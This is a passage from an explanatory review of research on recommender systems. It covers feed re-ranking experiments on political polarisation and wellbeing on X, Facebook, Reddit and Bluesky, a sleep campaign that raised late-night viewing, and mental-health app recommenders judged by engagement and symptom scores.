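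Suppose users click on 16% of random notifications and 20% of chosen ones, and half of the chosen ones are unvalued. If users click on unvalued notifications 16% of the time, they must click on valued ones 24% of the time to make the average 20%, so 40% of the clicked notifications are unvalued (0.5 × 16% ÷ 20%). If users reject 2% of the notifications they click on, and reject only unvalued ones, they reject 5% of the unvalued notifications they click on (2% ÷ 40%). Now suppose they reject only 0.5% of the notifications they both click on and reply to. At the same 5% rejection rate, a tenth of these are unvalued, so the probability of value is 90%.

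Milli and colleagues fitted the full model to three days of Twitter's data. They also tried a version that ignored how opening a notification affects the chance of rejecting it.

| Action | Probability of value, full model | Probability without that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.652 | 0.316 |
| Watching a video | 0.772 | 0.254 |
| Following a link | 0.836 | 0.320 |
| Replying | 0.932 | 0.570 |

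The starting probability was 0.5, so the second, simpler version treats clicking on a notification as evidence against its value. People often have to open something to find out that they dislike it, and this version wrongly counts the opening itself as a bad sign. The full model also captures patterns that a weighted sum would miss. It gives a probability of 0.906 when a user stays in the app for a long time after opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 0.641 when the long stay follows a click inside the app, presumably because that user was already there.

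This method elegantly reduces many arbitrary weights to a few stated assumptions, and engineers can refit the model when habits change. But the results depend heavily on those assumptions. One is that some random notifications are valuable to somebody. If Twitter's algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the extra clicks on its notifications would count as evidence of value, and the estimate would again favor clicks. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call that step heuristic.

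The choice of anchor matters even more. Explicit rejection is a useful signal. When Facebook added a model that predicted dislikes to its ranking in 2022, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. But few people use buttons like "See less often", and some use them strategically to suppress posts they oppose. People also reject what annoys them at the time. A user who enjoys a stream of silly notifications and later regrets the evening never clicks the button, so the model would treat the notifications as valuable to her. A positive anchor has problems too, since Twitter users sometimes liked a tweet only to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

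Milli and colleagues chose not to report engagement results because they reasoned that engagement can't validate a measure designed to differ from it. They proposed other tests, such as whether the measure predicts users' answers about what they value, and whether more people complain or leave once a platform ranks by it. They did not report results for either test, so the evidence for their measure is that its probabilities come out in a sensible order.

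## What happened when feeds were re-ranked for social and personal outcomes

Companies ran most of the tests described so far and judged them by how much people used the service or by users' answers about single items. To learn whether ranking changes how people feel about their political opponents or their own lives, researchers have to alter real feeds and then survey the users. Several teams have done this around American elections. They usually measure affective polarisation, the tendency to feel warm towards one's own party and cold towards the other.

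### From chronological feeds to partisan hostility

Around the 2020 presidential election, academics working with Meta ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which they ordered posts by time, reduced reshared posts, lowered the ranking of sources that shared the user's politics, and removed political adverts. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

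These results could mean that feeds hardly influence political feeling, or that the experiments changed the wrong thing. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) favoured the second explanation in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A post from the other party may be an insult or a fair argument, so showing more or fewer of that party's posts is an imprecise way to reduce hostility. The researchers instead targeted hostile posts directly.

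In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X, and 1,256 of them finished the study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds at the start.

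After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered feeds for a week in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The first pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The second inserted about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-degree feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval only just excludes zero, but the results are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed shifted ratings in opposite directions in two separately randomised groups.

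The re-ranking also changed people's emotions, but only briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, reported anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when the extension demoted hostile posts and rose by about 5 when it added them. A survey after the experiment found no difference in the emotions people associated with the past week's reading.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reshares or time on X. This is weak evidence that a company could demote hostile posts without losing engagement, because the study was too small to measure engagement well. In the second experiment, treated users reshared 1.07% of posts and the control group reshared 0.52%, but even that twofold difference was not statistically significant.

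### How the Prosocial Ranking Challenge chose its outcomes

Jonathan Stray and a large group of academics wanted to test several ranking methods at once, on more than one platform and for months instead of days. They held a competition for methods proposed by researchers, judged by a panel of specialists. Three entries won places in the test. The organisers added two methods of their own, based on software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for those two.

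The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers published the outcomes they would measure while they were still inviting entries. In *Dependent Variables*, they grouped these outcomes under conflict, wellbeing and information, and explained that the list had to be short because participants will answer only a limited number of questions. Entrants could aim at a single outcome, but the organisers would test every method against the whole list, so they could detect a decline in one outcome even if another improved.

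Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, entered ten primary outcomes in a public registry on 29 August 2024, eight days before the first method went live:

- mental health, measured with the WHO-5
- support for violence by one's own party
- beliefs about the other party's support for violence
- affective polarisation
- empathy with the other party
- knowledge of recent news
- meaningful connections on the platforms
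- other experiences there, such as learning something useful or seeing content that is "bad for the world"
- negative emotions while reading the feed
- time on the platforms and rate of engagement

Registering outcomes in advance prevents researchers from searching the results for a favourable measure. Stray and colleagues disclose several departures from their plan. They merged the two outcomes about connections and experiences into one index, and they dropped the engagement rate because a software fault had lost records of which Facebook posts people viewed. The registration also carelessly described the polarisation index as a sum of standardised answers about both parties, which, taken literally, would give a high score to somebody who liked both. The researchers instead used the standard method of subtracting feelings about the other party from feelings about one's own.

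### Five ranking methods on three platforms

Participants installed a Chrome extension on a desktop or laptop computer. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension sent the first posts in the feed, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which returned them rearranged or partly replaced. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that every group experienced the same delay.

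| Method | What it did to the feed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 2,729 |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect or curiosity | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered those with insults, threats, fearmongering or moral outrage | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes | 1,391 |
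| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to find valuable | 1,433 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the day's posts | 1,444 |

These groups add up to 9,709 people. The main sample of 9,386 leaves out those who never completed the first survey.

The two Jigsaw methods differ by a simple formula. Uprank Bridging sorts by B, the average score for the six constructive qualities. The second method subtracts half of M, a score for manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering, and half of T, a score for toxicity:

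score = B − ½ M − ½ T

Suppose a calm explanation of a tax bill has B = 0.5, M = 0.1 and T = 0, while a furious but personal story about the same bill has B = 0.6, M = 0.7 and T = 0.3. Uprank Bridging ranks the story first, by 0.6 to 0.5, while the second method ranks the explanation first, by 0.45 to 0.10. Each method moved the average post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

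Four of the five methods aimed to reduce polarisation, and Add News aimed to improve knowledge of the news. All five used judgements about text as a proxy for an effect on readers. The Diverse Approval team did not systematically check its language model's ratings against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, so a poor result for that method could be due to inaccurate ratings even if the idea is sound.

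### Who stayed in the study

Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and most people dropped out. About 255,000 people started a screening survey, 90,700 qualified, and 17,095 installed the extension. Only 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for a week. The researchers suspect that many people uninstalled it at once because they were confused about when they would be paid. The survey just before the November election received 5,700 responses, and the last one, in January 2025, received 3,739. The researchers had hoped for as many as 12,000.

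The researchers found no sign that the altered feeds had changed who stayed in the study. In the control group, 53.4% of people completed at least one later survey, and the treated groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People whose background made them likely to respond did so equally often in the treated and control groups. The findings still describe an unusual population of Americans who do much of their browsing on a computer and were willing to have their feeds re-ranked for $10. About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way.

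The study ran for six months, but the survey results cover a shorter period. By the pre-election survey, the two Jigsaw methods had been running for about eight weeks, and the three competition winners for three or four weeks on X and Reddit but only one or two on Facebook. By the January survey, participants had used the altered feeds for three to four months. The published estimates combine the two surveys.

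### Less hostility, slightly worse experiences

The table gives the effects of all five methods together. The confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| User experience | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
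| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to +0.055 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to +0.071 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to +0.066 |

Polarisation fell very slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of growing hostility, since the American gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year. The average gap is 40 degrees, so it shrank by less than 4%, and the thermometer result on its own narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

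About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. Stray and colleagues describe Piccardi's experiment as finding a similar effect of 2.1 degrees, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. If changes in feeling towards each party contributed equally to the 1.5 degrees, the comparable figure for the longer study is about 0.75 degrees.

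Testing many outcomes also raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. The organisers' draft plan included a correction for this, but the published significance levels are uncorrected. A strict correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value of 0.005 or lower. The decline in user experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not. The polarisation result does have some other support, because most of the methods were designed to produce it and all five estimates point in the same direction.

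The user experience measure comes from questions about the past two weeks, such as whether people had made a meaningful connection on each platform or seen something that affected them negatively. The decline came mainly from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both added posts from accounts people did not follow, and news is often unpleasant. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results post, adds that the team never had time to try the methods on users and improve them.

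Of the five methods, Add News produced the largest fall in polarisation (−0.044) but also the worst user experience, and it had no detectable effect on news knowledge, which it was designed to raise. A team would have judged it a failure if it had measured only news knowledge, but the best of the five if it had measured only polarisation. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had a better balance of outcomes, with nearly the same fall in polarisation (−0.042) and no significant decline in user experience. However, the study was too small to show that any method outperformed another.

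### Time on each platform

The paper's subtitle claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". The extension recorded how many minutes a day people actively used each site on their computers.

| Platform | Average minutes a day | Published effect, all methods | Two Jigsaw methods alone | Plain average of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.5 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.29 |
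| X | 3.0 | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.13 |
| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

The published effects for all five methods are practically identical to those for the two Jigsaw methods, even though the samples differ by hundreds of thousands of daily records. This is probably because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days from the start of their treatment. The control group's day count began in September, when the Jigsaw methods started, so almost nobody in that group can be compared with people whose treatment began in October. If so, the headline figures describe only the two Jigsaw methods.

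This matters most for X, where the increase in use is the paper's most surprising result. Four of the five methods raised time on X, but Diverse Approval cut it by half a minute a day, and a plain average of the five is less than half the published increase. The researchers do not know why use rose on X and fell elsewhere.

The result still shows that a company's existing ranking does not necessarily keep people on the platform longest. The Facebook result fits the paper's subtitle less well. Use fell by 0.37 minutes, which is nearly 7% of the average and more than twice the 3% drop Facebook saw after ten days of its own test of a chronological feed. Some of that time may have moved to phones, where the extension could not measure it.

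### How many people it takes to find a small effect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a simple comparison of two equal groups after treatment, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. To detect an effect of 0.03, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. Because the formula divides by d squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

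The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had fewer than 10,000 participants, and only about half answered a later survey. It could detect such a small effect because all participants had answered the same questions beforehand. People differ greatly in how they feel about the other party, and most of those differences existed before the study began. If answers to the first and last surveys have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first survey multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − r².

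| Correlation with the first survey | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| No first survey | 17,400 |
| 0.5 | 13,100 |
| 0.8 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 3,300 |

Stray and colleagues used a similar method, comparing how much each person's answers changed. Their standard error for polarisation was 0.012. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives about 0.034, the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting. If the true effect is 0.027, a study like this would detect it only about 60% of the time. When power is that low, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, so the true effect may well be smaller than the published one.

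### What the null result on wellbeing rules out

The study measured mental health by summing standardised answers to the five WHO-5 statements. The supplement lists five possible answers to each statement, while the standard questionnaire has six, so the scores don't convert exactly to the usual 0 to 100 scale.

The estimated effect on wellbeing was −0.003 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.040 to +0.034, which excludes any large average benefit or harm. An experiment that paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by roughly 0.06 standard deviations. This study would probably have detected an improvement that large from the five methods. But it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a wellbeing effect of 0.027, the size of the effect on polarisation, because the standard error for wellbeing was larger, at 0.019.

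The study also did not test a recommender that aimed at wellbeing. None of its five methods learned from people's answers about mood, sleep or interest in life, or ranked posts higher because they were likely to improve those answers. A system trained on such answers might favour posts from close friends, or show people less at two in the morning, but none of the five could have learned to do either. The study does show that a slightly less hostile feed does not by itself make people feel noticeably better.

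Removing hostile content may make some people feel worse. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on the same platforms, run by three members of the challenge's core team and another economist. They hid any post or comment that software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. After six weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people with the filter than in the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points.

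Part of the control group had lost a similar number of posts at random and showed no such effect, so seeing fewer posts doesn't by itself explain the harm. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think happened because the filter hid what people's friends and political allies were arguing about. The effect on symptoms was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

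This experiment's results are less certain than they look, because only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and the researchers added the loneliness questions too late for the first wave's main survey. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which moved toxic posts down without deleting them, had practically no effect on WHO-5 scores in a larger sample. Moving toxic posts down may do less harm than removing them, or the smaller study may have overestimated the effect. Either way, the finding is a good reason to measure personal outcomes even when a ranking has a social aim.

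### Full control of the feed on Bluesky

A browser extension can only rearrange what a platform sends and add what researchers supply, but Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build entire feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues used this to compare three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to a chronological feed, a feed that maximised predicted engagement, or one they called "diversified extremity".

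Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* says the third feed ranked people who post constantly and toxic posts lower, and constructive posts higher. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, however, Brady says the team made no decisions about content and only turned down the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies too much. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because a rule about accounts needs no judgement of what counts as toxic.

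Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users of the engagement feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts. Users of the diversified feed saw less toxicity and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

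These outcomes concern what people see and what they believe about others. A person can come to think the network is nastier without becoming more hostile. The feeds did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users also lean left, so they may meet few real opponents there.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological order, fewer reshares, fewer like-minded sources, no political adverts | Around the election | No detectable effect on polarisation |
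| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | One week after a three-day baseline | Other party rated 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five methods on Facebook, X and Reddit | Surveys after a few weeks and after three to four months | Thermometer gap 1.5 degrees narrower, no effect on wellbeing |
| Brady's team | Engagement, chronological and diversified feeds on Bluesky | Eight weeks | Engagement feed raised outrage and perceived hostility |

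The challenge's organisers attribute the difference from Meta's results to the content of the feeds. Meta's experiments changed the order or source of posts, while the later ones selected posts by their content. The Bluesky results only partly fit this explanation, because the chronological feed there ignores content but still contained much less outrage than the engagement feed. The findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because even a large experiment can miss an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

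Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform used one of their methods for everybody. Their extension did not work on phones, and people used the feeds it altered for about eight or nine minutes a day. With platform-wide use, users who became less hostile would also share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. All of this is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

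Some of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps. One Bluesky feed, MySky, already takes into account whether a post is constructive as well as how engaging it is likely to be. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. Because these people chose the feed themselves, comparing them with other users would not show how it affects people.

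### The sleep reminder that raised late-night use

In the experiments above, researchers changed the ranking from outside the platform. When a platform changes its own feed, the recommender learns from users' responses, which can defeat the purpose of the change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a large short-video platform to reduce unhealthy late-night viewing. Celebrities recorded brief videos urging people to go to bed, and the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users.

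Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. A recommender learns about a user's tastes only from the videos it shows her. If it wrongly predicts that she dislikes celebrity videos, it stops showing them and gets little further evidence, so the mistake can last indefinitely. The campaign interrupted this by showing such users celebrity videos anyway.

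A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one week can have a lasting effect. Suppose the system has shown a user 20 celebrity videos and she finished 4, a rate of 20%, and it regularly recommends only the kinds of video that she finishes at least 30% of the time. If it showed her one more and she finished it, the rate would rise to 5 out of 21, or 24%, which is still too low. During the campaign, she instead sees 10 more and finishes 6. The rate is now 10 out of 30, or 33%, so the system keeps recommending celebrity videos after the campaign ends. The campaign has given her a message about sleep, but it has also made the system better at keeping her watching.

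Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but it doesn't show how. To find out, Luo and colleagues traced the sequence of events in the platform's records. Treated users saw more of the promoted videos and responded to them, and their later recommendations gave more weight to related content. If the algorithm's learning explains the extra use, the effect should depend on how much of this content a user was already getting, so they also compared users on that basis. They conclude that the evidence as a whole favours learning by the algorithm over novelty or persuasion.

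Habit is harder to rule out. A week of later nights could keep people on the app for a while under any algorithm, and a recommender will show more of whatever people have begun to watch, whether their habits or its recommendations changed first. The platform could distinguish the two explanations by excluding responses to the campaign from the training data for a random half of the treated users. If late-night use then returned to normal in that half but stayed high in the other, the recommender's learning would be responsible. Excluding those responses would also let the platform run a sleep campaign without training its algorithm to counteract it.

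## Recommenders whose purpose is better mental health

Developers of apps for depression have often built their recommenders to predict what people will use, and have then judged them by use as well. Yet these apps should be the easiest place to build a recommender around its intended outcome. People install them because they want to be less depressed, so developers don't need to argue about what the recommender should achieve. Developers also have an accepted measure of success in the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire described earlier.

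Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Digital Phenotyping for App Recommendations and Sustained Engagement*, cite a study of 93 mental-health apps in which the median app kept only 3.9% of its users after 15 days. They argue that even the most effective app can't help somebody who never opens it. However, it doesn't follow that the app people use most will help them most.

### IntelliCare's weekly recommendations

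IntelliCare is a set of small Android apps from Northwestern University. At the time of its main trial it had 12 clinical apps, each teaching one technique, such as setting goals, relaxing or questioning a gloomy thought. Most took less than 30 seconds to use. Another app, the Hub, could recommend a new one each week.

In an early field trial, the Hub recommended apps at random because the developers had no basis for choosing. Kwasny, Schueller and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Use of Multiple Mental Health Apps Within a Platform*, analysed app use among the 96 people who completed the trial and found that use of some apps was correlated. For example, people who used the relaxation app a lot also tended to use the sleep app. A person's use of one app might therefore help predict which other app they would use.

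The later recommendation engine worked on this principle. It used the records of about 100,000 people who had downloaded the apps from Google's store to pick apps that a person with a given pattern of use was likely to use. The field trial had symptom scores for fewer than 100 people, so data on the intended outcome were scarce here too, even though everybody agreed on what that outcome was.

Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations*, tested the engine on 301 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. They ran a factorial trial, which tests two treatments at once by randomly assigning people to every combination of them.

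| | Weekly recommendations | No recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Coach, mainly by text message | 74 people | 76 people |
| No coach | 75 people | 76 people |

Treatment lasted eight weeks, and the researchers followed people for another six months. They measured anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The next table compares everyone who received recommendations with everyone who didn't.

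| Outcome | Recommendations | No recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Median app sessions in eight weeks | 232 | 202 |
| Average PHQ-9 at the start | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Average PHQ-9 after eight weeks | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Average PHQ-9 six months later | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Average GAD-7 at the start | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Average GAD-7 after eight weeks | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Average GAD-7 six months later | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Recommendations produced a statistically significant increase in use, of about 15%, and had no detectable effect on anxiety. Mohr and colleagues conclude that recommendations also improved depression, and call the difference large, but the averages give little support for this. Over the eight weeks, PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 5.5 points with recommendations and 5.3 without. Six months later, the people without recommendations had improved slightly more.

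The claim rests on a test of whether the gap between the groups changed over time (p = 0.04). A gap that opens and then closes can produce a significant result on that test, and the averages show roughly that pattern. The researchers' model adjusts for differences between people, which the averages do not, so the result may reflect a real effect. But the researchers ran many tests, and the trial was only large enough to detect clinical effects of at least about a third of a standard deviation, while the gap at eight weeks was about an eighth of a standard deviation.

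Both groups' scores fell by more than the 5 points that clinicians consider relevant. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since people tend to join a trial when they feel bad and often recover somewhat without help. The trial had no untreated group for comparison, because anyone could download the apps for free.

The coaching results make app use look like an even poorer guide to whether people's mental health improves. People with a coach tried more apps than people without one (a median of 11, against 7) but had no more sessions. Their anxiety still fell significantly more, and the effect on their depression only just missed significance. Recommendations in this trial increased the number of sessions but did not help with anxiety.

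The trial also did not test whether the engine chose good recommendations. Its control group received no recommendations, so any benefit could have come from a weekly nudge to try something new rather than from the engine's choices. The researchers would have needed a third group that received random recommendations, like those in the field trial, to separate the two effects.

### Completed cards and vetted apps

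Ginger, an app that employers and health plans provide, offers text-based coaching, therapy and a library of more than 200 "content cards", such as meditations, videos and breathing exercises. *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care* (Chaturvedi, Aylward and colleagues, 2023) describes its recommender. All of the paper's authors worked for the company that runs Ginger. One method matches cards to what a user told her coach. A language model turns each important message and each card's description into a list of numbers, and the system recommends the cards whose numbers are closest to those of any message. Another method uses people's answers to two sign-up questions.

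Chaturvedi and colleagues judged the methods mainly by how often people finished a card they had opened, using records from 14,018 users in the summer of 2021.

| Source of the card | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Matched to the coaching conversation | 46.9% |
| Matched to the sign-up answers | 42.1% |
| Random recommendation | 37.1% |
| Sent by the coach | 36.9% |

Ginger did not assign these methods at random. Users got cards matched to a conversation only if they had recently had a conversation of more than 15 messages, and random cards only if they had answered "something else" to both sign-up questions. The first group was probably keener from the start. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that their results don't show cause and effect, and they plan randomised trials.

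The last row of the table is a good reason to distrust completion as a measure of quality. People finished the cards their own coach had sent about as often as cards picked at random. If completion measured quality, this would mean that a trained coach who had just spoken to someone chose no better than chance. Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect that people found it tiresome to scroll back through the chat. Coaches may also have set harder exercises. Either way, a recommender that learned from completion would learn to avoid what coaches recommend, and because the study didn't measure symptoms, we can't tell whether that would be a mistake.

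The Toolbox, an Australian service, used a quiz about users' goals, rather than predicted use, to recommend health and wellbeing apps. Researchers and mental-health experts reviewed candidate apps, young people rated them, and 46 made the final list. In *Efficacy of a Web-Based Guided Recommendation Service*, Bidargaddi, Musiat and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 387 people aged 16 to 25 to get access either immediately or after four weeks.

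At four weeks, people with access scored 0.63 points higher on a 14-item wellbeing questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.26 to 3.53. Scores had a standard deviation of about 16, so an average benefit much larger than a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Bidargaddi and colleagues say the finding casts doubt on such apps for young people who aren't ill.

The trial is less conclusive about the recommendations themselves. The researchers couldn't measure whether anyone used the recommended apps, and about half the participants, including 55% of those with access to The Toolbox, didn't answer the final questionnaire. In brief check-ins, mood, energy, rest and sleep declined slightly with each login in the control group and held steady in the group with access. But people chose how often to log in, and Bidargaddi and colleagues can't tell whether The Toolbox or the study's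 own website caused the difference. Still, the trial suggests that expert vetting and stated goals are not enough to make recommendations effective.

### Does more use lead to recovery?

A recommender that predicted app use would serve its intended outcome, better mental health, if using an app more made people recover. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies from randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety. Thirteen had enough data to combine, and the correlation between use and improvement across them was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21).

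A correlation of 0.16 means use accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how much people improved. If use and improvement both followed bell curves, the heavier user of two randomly chosen patients would have improved more about 55% of the time. Another seven studies reported no significant association but gave no figures. When Linardon and colleagues counted the correlations in these studies as zero, the overall correlation fell to 0.11.

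The studies used more than 40 measures of engagement. They tested 42 associations between engagement and depression, and nine were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Improvement correlated somewhat more strongly with completed activities (0.19) than with the number of sessions (0.12), though the difference could easily be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, since finishing an exercise is closer to treatment than opening an app.

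The data come from randomised trials, but these did not randomly assign how much people used the apps. People who feel better may keep using an app because it seems to work. Motivated people may both use the app and take up running. Mohr and colleagues point out that the bias can also go the other way, because someone may open an app more often in a bad week. Linardon and colleagues want trials that randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

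IntelliCare's trial comes fairly close, since random assignment to recommendations raised use. Across its participants, each extra session was associated with a PHQ-9 score about 0.01 points lower at the end of treatment. Even if the sessions caused the whole difference, the 30 extra sessions would have lowered scores by only about 0.3 points. At that rate, a recommender would have to add roughly 500 sessions per person to lower scores by 5 points.

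### Predicting improvement is not enough

Another approach is to predict symptoms directly. *Digital Phenotyping Data to Predict Symptom Improvement and Mental Health App Personalization* (Currey and Torous, 2023) followed 67 American students for 28 days with an app that collected survey answers and phone sensor data, such as location. Given one student whose PHQ-9 depression score had improved and one whose score had not, the model would rank the two correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate for anxiety (60%) and loneliness (58%).

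The app also suggested extra activities based on students' data. One third of the students received the suggestions in automated emails signed with a researcher's name, one third received them from a bot called Marvin, and the rest received none. The three groups did not differ significantly in activities completed or in changes in depression or anxiety. With about 20 students in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

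A larger study might have found an effect, but to recommend well, a system still has to estimate how much a recommendation would help each person, rather than forecast who will improve. Suppose a model gives one student an 80% chance of improving and another a 30% chance, and a breathing exercise would raise those chances to 81% and 45%. The exercise would help the second student far more, but the forecasts alone don't show this.

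Dwyer and colleagues used similar phone data to match people with one of four apps. A staff member reviewed each person's data with them and recommended an app, while people in the control group chose their own. Of the 82 people who enrolled, 47 finished. The researchers judged the method by engagement and say they did not design the study to assess clinical impact. They report more screen time among people who received a recommendation, but for one of the two apps with enough users to analyse, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.36). The control group, however, rated its own engagement very slightly higher.

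### Near-term outcomes for distant goals

Researchers who design adaptive phone interventions have a more systematic way to deal with outcomes that are slow to appear. These interventions determine several times a day whether to send someone a prompt, and what kind. Their designers specify in advance a distal outcome, which is the long-term goal, and a proximal outcome, which is a short-term change they expect to lead to it.

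*Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives an example from a study of people trying to stop smoking. The distal outcome was seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12. The proximal outcome was whether the person had used a self-control technique in the past hour. Every two hours, the phone could suggest an easy technique, a harder one, or nothing.

Commercial developers often don't state the long-term outcome they intend. According to *Systematic evaluation of commercially available pain‐management mHealth apps for chronic pain*, every app in a British review had short-term goals, but fewer than half had long-term goals, and reviewers sometimes had to infer what these were.

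Researchers test whether a prompt works by running a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each decision to send a prompt instead of randomising each person. If a phone randomly sends or withholds a prompt twice a day for 70 days, one participant provides 140 small experiments. Researchers estimate the prompt's effect by comparing what people did after a prompt with what they did after no prompt. Each participant still has only one long-term outcome, so the trial gives far better evidence about effects in the next hour than about effects at week 12.

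HeartSteps is an app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk. According to *Did we personalize?* (2023), its trial had 91 users and three periods. In the second, which lasted a week, users received suggestions with fixed probabilities. In the third, a reinforcement learning algorithm made the decisions. Its reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. Going from 100 steps to 200 therefore increases the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a few very active half-hours don't dominate what the algorithm learns.

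This reward arrives quickly and clearly relates to the prompt, but it can be high even when the prompt does no good. If a prompt at noon leads someone to take her evening walk early, the algorithm receives a high reward although she has walked no further that day. An early report, *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), found that eight participants averaged 125 more steps per half-hour than in their first week, before they had the app. That comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of better weather or the app's novelty.

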